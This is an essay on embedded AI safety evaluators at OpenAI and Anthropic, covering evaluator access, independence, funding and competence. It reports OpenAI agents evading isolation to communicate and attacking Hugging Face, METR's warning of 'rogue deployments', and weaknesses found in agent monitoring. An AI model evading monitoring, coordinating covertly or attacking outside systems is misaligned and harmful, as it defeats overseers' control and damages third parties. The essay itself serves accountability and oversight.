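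Evaluators need time to use the access they get inside a company. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate on site. According to the magazine Mother Jones, they had two days at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that those agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation still produced a detailed public report, but six days inside a company are not enough to read everything that matters.

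### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The first of its three proposals was that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators such as METR would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and how well aligned its models were.

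Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company that day. He too used the phrase "employee-like access", which had no agreed meaning. An employee can usually read internal messages, ask someone on another team a question and come across problems they weren't looking for. An evaluator who has to request each document can't do any of these things, even if the company grants every request.

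Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix what assessors found before they published it. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a safety rule, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

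In October METR proposed a more exact standard. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted evaluators to ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. An obvious objection to "employee-like access" is that most employees can't see everything either. METR's wording addresses this by comparing evaluators with researchers doing the same work rather than with the average employee.

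METR wanted to use this access to survey misalignment broadly, including the worst outcomes that a developer's agents could plausibly cause. It also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. Even there, METR's "employee-like" access has exceptions. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators. That would matter most if a company lost interest, because it can narrow a voluntary promise at any time.

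### Three weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a form of embedded evaluation before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's agents, separately from the Hugging Face investigation. The two researchers had access to internal code and documentation and could talk to some of the technical staff. But OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed on the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

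The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and security controls. That is a good result for three weeks' work by two people, although it doesn't prove that they needed to work inside the company to find them.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, because METR and Redwood had agreed to publish no more than that and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Earlier in the year, METR could tell readers of its report on four AI developers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without a similar statement, readers of the OpenAI pilot's summary can't tell whether the missing material is a minor detail or the most serious finding. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

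OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the patches. As with GPT-5.5's safeguards, the public had to rely on the company's statement that the problems were fixed. The evaluators also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

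The evaluators' deep access in the summer did not let them check repairs that OpenAI made after they left. Future agreements should include a return visit, which would have taken fairly little work in this case because both researchers already knew the system and how they had got around it.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. In the week before 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

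OpenAI first said the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the company accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation, but reports did not identify the material or the organisation. In a longer statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

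The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

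On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they feared the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

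The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and nobody outside the company can check what its managers told them in private. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since someone whose job is to brief evaluators could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, especially if the rule is vague.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an OpenAI employee who read about them could reasonably decide to say as little as possible to an evaluator. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, as would a promise not to punish anyone who follows them.

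### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the analysis of what happens inside a model.

The terms differ a great deal. Transluce's terms come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other terms in the table come mainly from thezvi, who quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length, and from press reports. METR's entry on payment reflects its general policy, as stated in its *Featured Research*. "Not reported" marks terms that the press reports leave out.

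| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing models' internals |
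| **Duration** | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| **Team** | Six people | Not reported | Size not reported; OpenAI approves each member | Interpretability researchers; number not reported |
| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased; training data, test results, intervention records, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems; details not reported |
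| **Contact with staff** | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | Not reported | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Works with OpenAI's researchers; rules not reported |
| **Payment** | Not reported | None for risk assessments, but it accepts free model use | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| **Redaction and publication** | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material; details not reported | One report; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Will publish some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

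METR's assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This is the clearest example in the four agreements of an evaluator following training from inside the company. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR's October proposal.

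Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. OpenAI's tests serve as evidence for its safety claims, but a good score is weak evidence about any behaviour the tests miss. The planned second assessment would also cover how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models, which an outside tester can rarely see.

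Goodfire's work is the hardest to describe as independent assessment, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. It looks more like what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less reason to believe that the models are safer.

### Too little access?

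Critics immediately compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Several assessors get material that outsiders rarely see, but critics object to the limits on what the assessors may investigate and whom they may question.

According to thezvi, an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none of the four agreements covers that. Amodei had included that check in his pledge. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step towards better ones. A narrow scope lets a small team study one training run properly in the time it might take to skim ten, but the team won't see problems elsewhere in the company.

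Contact with staff is also restricted. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That might deter an employee who wanted to report that their manager had ignored a warning. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

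Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual assessors, and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its overall verdict deserves some caution. Some screening is hard to avoid because AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Transluce's terms let OpenAI check Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company could use the same power to keep out an evaluator known for finding embarrassing faults. The power would be less worrying if OpenAI had to give a reason for each rejection and the evaluator could publish it.

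OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but not why they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to play down its own work. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left OpenAI. He had asked colleagues why they needed to, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted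 to withdraw quietly. The limited access could still prove to be a slow start, and the terms of the planned follow-up with Transluce will be an early indication.

Transluce has at least made it possible to check how OpenAI behaves. It can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

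### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator working inside a company may learn a lot that the public never hears. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, and access to such models is one of the main reasons to work inside a company, but Transluce can't publish any results about that model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which could act on them but is part of the foundation's own board.

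Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish a claim just because someone made it in conversation. If an engineer says a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo must establish this independently, for instance from the monitor's logs, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sound purpose, since employees can be mistaken and evaluators shouldn't publish rumours. It works well when there are logs to check. But it gives OpenAI the most control over matters that nobody wrote down, such as a manager's spoken instruction to skip a test, and interviews are most useful for learning about those matters. Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and readers would learn very little if Apollo could not describe it.

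Redaction can also weaken a report by an evaluator who had good access. In November METR published a review of how fast Anthropic was developing its AI. METR had begun the review before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic treats it as separate from its embedded evaluations. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

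Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his own. But he acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. The company did not want to reveal exactly what was driving the speed-up, partly for commercial reasons and partly because competitors could use the information to go faster themselves.

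There is a serious reason for some redactions, which is that a report meant to warn about the pace of AI development could speed it up. An evaluator can make such redactions less of a problem by stating whether anything removed was important to its conclusions, as METR did in its report on four developers, but readers then have to trust the evaluator about evidence they will never see.

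## What makes an evaluator independent?

Readers can more easily trust an evaluator that has nothing to lose by criticising the company. But the company may be paying the evaluator, or the evaluator may have helped design what it is testing.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify companies' management systems, describes four threats to an auditor's impartiality. An auditor faces a self-interest threat if its income depends on the client, and an intimidation threat if the client can punish it, for example by hiring someone else. Familiarity is a threat because people check their friends less carefully. A self-review threat arises when an auditor judges work that it did or advised on.

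### Why auditors may not give advice

Suppose an evaluator finds that a malware filter fails in long conversations and advises the developer to add a second filter. The developer adds one and asks the same evaluator to test it. If the second filter doesn't work, the evaluator has to report that its own advice was bad. Even an honest evaluator may miss the fault, just as developers can miss faults in their own safeguards.

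Under the 2015 edition of the certification standard, a certification body may not offer any consultancy on management systems. Consultancy includes writing a company's procedures or giving it specific advice on how to set up its system, but not general training. A person who has advised a company should not then audit it, although the standard accepts a gap of at least two years as a way to reduce the threat to impartiality.

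The ban also applies during the audit. An auditor who finds that a company has broken a requirement records the requirement and the evidence, but should not suggest the cause or the solution. The company identifies the cause and proposes a correction, and the certification body judges whether the correction is acceptable and whether it worked. In the example above, the evaluator would give the developer the conversations in which the filter failed and let it choose a fix. The UK institute and OpenAI seem to have divided the work on GPT-5.6 roughly this way.

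The US added a similar rule to its accounting law after the Enron scandal. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for the other work. Enron was hiding debt in outside partnerships, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

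Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following July. Section 201 bars an accounting firm that audits a public company from also keeping the company's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or acting as its management. The firm may still provide other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

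Section 201 deals with self-review better than with self-interest. Even if Andersen had never sold Enron any consulting, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect. Congress let companies continue to pay their own auditors, but made a committee of the board, rather than the managers, responsible for choosing the auditor and setting its fee.

It is therefore normal in both fields for an assessor to be barred from prescribing fixes. An AI evaluator's finding shouldn't be dismissed because the evaluator didn't say how to fix the fault, since a certification auditor isn't supposed to say that either. Assessors may still be capable of the work they are barred from doing. Most accountants could keep a client's books well, and they have to leave that to someone else only while they audit that client. The Frontier Model Forum's view that a good assessment includes "actionable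 recommendations" is harder to reconcile with these rules, at least if the same evaluator will check the repair.

### What the bans cost

The people who know a kind of work best have often done it or sold it. Accounting rules can exclude some of these people because a firm barred from auditing one company can still audit another. Frontier AI has far fewer specialists, so excluding them is harder.

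A waiting period makes the shortage worse. After two years away, an engineer who used to build OpenAI's filters might know little about the ones it uses now. The engineer could assess Anthropic's filters immediately without reviewing their own work, but might still own OpenAI shares, which could gain value if a rival's model looked unsafe. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their equity right away.

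Evaluators may also sell tools. Goodfire, for example, will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to thezvi. The platform may be the best available for this, but if OpenAI later relied on it to monitor training, Goodfire would be a poor choice to assess that monitoring.

A complete ban on advice also deprives the developer of useful knowledge, because a tester who has broken a filter twenty times may understand its weaknesses better than the engineers who built it. One solution is to let that tester explain everything, including how to repair the filter, and have a different organisation do the retest. This preserves more knowledge than a ban, but it costs more and takes up more of the time of scarce specialists. The second organisation would still need to see the original attack.

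### When the client doesn't choose the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where certain polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to run a two-year trial involving 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

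About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff also did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors in this group earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the plants that had not chosen them. Their honesty therefore depended on the arrangement, and a regulator couldn't have fixed the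 problem just by looking for more honest auditors.

The new system also led plants to cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the worst polluters. However, the researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks.

The main lesson for AI is that a company shouldn't both choose and pay its evaluator. The incentive in Gujarat was the hope of being hired again, and a firm that tests safeguards for a living would have the same incentive. But nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results. A biased AI evaluator would more likely choose an easy test or understate a serious failure, which would be harder to detect than a false reading.

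Back-checks would work for some AI evaluations. If an evaluator reports that a filter stopped 98 per cent of 3,000 requests, a second team can resend a sample of those requests to the same version. If the evaluator reports that it spent two weeks looking for a jailbreak and found none, the second team can look too, but finding one wouldn't prove that the first team had been careless or dishonest. A back-check also has to happen before the developer changes the model.

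Random assignment needs several evaluators who can do the same job. Measuring smoke from a chimney is routine, but perhaps only a few organisations can test whether a safeguard stops an AI system from giving advice on biological weapons. Choosing between even two of them at random would still prevent the developer from picking the more lenient one. The reduction in emissions is the result least likely to carry over to AI, because the plants answered to a regulator that could fine or close them, whereas an AI company may be free to ignore a truthful but unfavourable report.

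### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator itself and is paying it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. The announcement doesn't give Accenture's fee.

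Anthropic acknowledged the problem with this arrangement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

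Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that they were forming a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic called this its largest deployment to date, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.

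Accenture is therefore a second party as well as an evaluator, because it uses the system it assesses. It also earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude. If Faculty found that Claude's safeguards were badly flawed, Accenture might have to warn clients about a product it had helped to install. Accenture also has reasons to want to know about faults, since it depends on Claude and could suffer if clients discovered them first. But those reasons would apply even if the findings stayed private, and the public needs an evaluator that is also willing to publish them.

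Accenture's size doesn't guarantee its independence. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, it would make up about 0.3 per cent of the firm's income over the five years. But Enron provided only about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000, and it was still a huge client for the partners who worked on its account and decided what to challenge. Anthropic may be similarly important to the people at Faculty. Accenture also sells services based on OpenAI's models and announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes it less dependent on Anthropic, but not a more obvious choice to evaluate either company.

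On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wanted no frontier AI company to own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment or other reward to depend on what the evaluators find.

The letter's three minimum conditions would allow Anthropic to pay Accenture a fixed fee for its evaluations. Accenture would struggle to meet the second condition, because a joint business group and tens of thousands of Claude Code users are hard to describe as anything but significant commercial business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out this conflict. Accenture could reduce it by separating Faculty's evaluators from the teams that sell Claude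 and making sure that the evaluators' pay and promotion don't depend on those sales, but the company would still have an interest in both the evaluations and the sales.

### METR's funding and personal ties

METR has no comparable business with the companies it evaluates. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its money comes mostly from foundations and individual donors. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income by giving technical help to the European AI Office. When Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, METR was discussing a pilot of embedded evaluation at Anthropic that METR would fund itself.

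METR does accept large amounts of free model use, which weakens the policy. An evaluator has to use the model it is testing, and charging METR for that would make little sense. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for that use. A company that disliked a report could withdraw this benefit. METR would be more independent if it paid for any use unrelated to evaluating the company that provides the access.

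The objections to METR mostly concern personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

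The familiarity threat is real, and METR's own disclosure supports Gyges's point. But accounting rules on personal relationships apply mainly to people who work on an audit or can influence it, so a close friendship elsewhere in the firm doesn't normally disqualify the whole firm. METR could assign staff without close ties to Anthropic, but its website listed only about two dozen technical staff in November 2026, so this would be difficult, especially if the best qualified had the most friends at the company. Moving out of the shared office would be easier. Changing METR's funding or staff would not answer the objection about authority, which applies to every voluntary evaluator, including Accenture.

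Another objection concerns the source of METR's donations. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that they trace back to the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz said that his foundation held all the Anthropic shares and that he did not benefit personally. Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations through which Bass said the money had reached METR, denied having received the shares. METR's published list of supporters doesn't mention Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, but the list is incomplete.

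Even if Bass were right, this would be a weaker conflict of interest than being paid by a client, because the incentive is less direct than the fear of losing a contract after an unfavourable report. A foundation with Anthropic shares would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, and METR might hope for some of it. The conflict still matters to readers, and METR could address it by publishing how much each major donor gives and whether that donor has a substantial stake in a frontier AI company. Its donation policy, as its website describes it, excludes employees of these companies but not their investors.

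Judged by the three conditions in the September letter, METR does better than Accenture:

| Condition in the letter | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI company owns or governs it | Yes | Yes |
| No other significant commercial business with such companies | No: joint business group and large-scale use of Claude | Yes, although it accepts free model use |
| No payment or reward depends on its findings | No such payment reported; it may hope for more work | No payment for risk assessments; it may hope to keep its access |

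The letter's three conditions don't cover friendships, shared offices or donors' investments, so an evaluator could meet all three and still be too close to Anthropic. Conversely, a firm with large commercial ties to Anthropic might send people who have never met anyone there. It would be sensible to check for both problems, and to use two evaluators with different conflicts when a claim is important enough to justify two assessments.

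### Who should pay?

Some evaluators think evaluators should not take developers' money. AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives and took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead argues for paying evaluators fairly, as part of building an industry modelled on larger and older ones.

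Apollo has a point, because work that nobody pays for is hard to sustain. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluation needs "a viable business model". Donors can lose interest, and there may not be enough of them to pay for audits of every major developer. But if developers have to provide the money, they can still pay evaluators indirectly.

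Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie used in 2025. Even the lower figure would cover several of the less demanding whole-company audits, which Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest far more, an average of at least $200 million a year.

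This is close to the arrangement in Gujarat, but it matters who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to administer it, with advice from industry and civil society, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. If only a few companies contributed, one of them could threaten to leave after a bad report. Even competing companies might also share an interest in lenient evaluators. Compulsory contributions would remove the threat to leave, and keeping contributors off the committee that selects evaluators would limit their shared influence.

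Public funding would end evaluators' financial dependence on developers, but governments have interests too. A government might want a domestic company to succeed, or to punish a company whose executives had criticised it. A multi-year grant that ministers couldn't withdraw because of a particular finding would protect evaluators' independence better than a contract renewed after each evaluation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers contractors and grants for developing evaluations, and recommends brokering relationships between outside evaluators and AI companies.

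A broker could assign the evaluator as well as introduce the two sides. It could keep a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of test, exclude those with a conflict of interest, and draw one of the rest at random. The developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a security problem, but could not choose the replacement. This would work whoever paid, although in Gujarat the researchers combined assignment with central payment. A developer that wanted independent evaluation could agree to this arrangement before any law required it.

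### Limiting familiarity

Evaluators paid by a fund can still become friends with the people they assess or hope for a job with them. Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing a company's evaluator after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. The new evaluator may notice what the old one had come to accept, but will have to learn how the company's systems work. This drawback is especially serious for embedded evaluation. METR and Redwood had only just become familiar with OpenAI's monitoring system when their three weeks ended.

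Rotating people can be better than rotating organisations. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the lead partner on an audit must step down after five years, but the accounting firm may stay. An AI evaluator could replace its lead assessor every year or two and keep some of the team for continuity. Five years would cover many generations of models, and a lead assessor could grow very close to a developer in that time.

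A cooling-off period limits movement between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Sarbanes-Oxley stops a firm from auditing a company for a year if the company has hired one of the firm's auditors into a top finance job. Without such a rule, evaluators might go easy on a company they hoped to join. A long ban on taking jobs at AI companies could discourage good people from becoming evaluators, so higher pay may also help. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs.

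Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can start it without anyone's permission. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that METR contributed to and Transluce will use at OpenAI, gives them a common way to report the conditions they worked under. A reader who knows that a developer chose the evaluator, paid it and edited its report can give the findings less weight. Sometimes the details are reassuring. METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but also that the work was unpaid and METR approved the final text.

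People may not discount conflicted advice enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more than advisers who kept it secret, and participants did not fully correct for the exaggeration. The effect may be smaller for evaluators who publish under their own names, because they have reputations to protect. Still, if a developer can remove a conflict, such as choosing its own evaluator, removing it is better than disclosing it.

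## How can evaluators prove their competence?

An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still be bad at the work. As evidence of their competence, evaluators can offer credentials, a record of past findings, and results from tests in which someone else planted faults for them to find.

### The skills a team needs

Suppose a developer claims that a new filter stops its model from helping people make biological weapons without obstructing legitimate research. To judge this, a team needs at least five skills:

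- machine learning, to run the model with and without the filter and notice if some other setting explains the difference
- experimental design and statistics, to decide how many requests to send and how much the result proves
- knowledge of the hazard, to tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon or only repeats a textbook (for a malware filter, this means cybersecurity instead of biology)
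- security engineering, to attack the filter and look for ways around it
- audit method, to sample records, interview staff and confirm that the version under test is the one in use.

Few people have all five. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) allows for this in ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems (the policies and processes by which a company governs its AI). Every auditor must know about AI and the principles of auditing, but the team can divide up the technical knowledge of what it is auditing, as long as its members together cover the scope of the audit.

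The standard defines that scope by field of AI (such as image recognition), by application (such as healthcare), or by both. An evaluator of safeguards should be just as specific, claiming competence in testing language-model filters against cyber misuse, for example, rather than in "AI safety". METR's experience with autonomous agents is little evidence that it could judge a biology filter.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a team lacking a skill can subcontract or form a consortium. ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter. It allows a certification body to bring in individual outside experts but not to outsource the audit, which stops a firm from endorsing work it can't check. For frontier AI, a consortium of accountants and model testers still seems more realistic.

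### Credentials

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least a year of work involving AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems (at least ten days or three audits).

These are sensible requirements for someone who will inspect a company's processes. But a person could meet them all without ever trying to jailbreak a model, and could get the year of AI experience by working on software that recommends films. The resulting certificate covers the management system, and it must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. A company can't properly use the certificate as evidence that a particular safeguard works.

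Two of the standard's other rules would be useful for frontier AI. Whoever reviews the audit report must have much the same knowledge as the auditors, although the person who makes the final decision may know less if someone else does the review. If a client withholds confidential records, the certification body must decide whether it can audit adequately without them. If it can't, the audit doesn't go ahead until the client grants access.

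Individuals can get certificates too. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates must already hold an auditing or accounting qualification, and those who pass must complete ten hours of AI training a year. ISACA says the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours.

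ISACA's *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* divides the subject into governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools. Digicomp's *ISACA Advanced in AI Audit*, a training company's course description, lists topics such as sampling, collecting evidence and responding to incidents. Someone with this knowledge could help a lot with a compliance review. But a multiple-choice exam can't show that a person can break a filter or design a good before-and-after test.

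So neither credential is designed to show that someone can judge frontier safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. An endorsement in cyber safeguards would fit the principle that competence is limited to particular areas, but without a practical exam it would be weak evidence of competence.

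### Track record

Goldman suggests that a track record may be a novice's best evidence of an expert's competence. An evaluator's record is easiest to check when it consists of faults that the developer can reproduce, such as jailbreaks. It is harder to credit an evaluator for finding nothing, because if nobody else finds a jailbreak in the following year, the evaluator may have been right or nobody may have looked very hard.

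Evaluators can also build a record by making predictions. In its May 2026 report on four AI developers, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust, but expected this to change substantially in the coming months. In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

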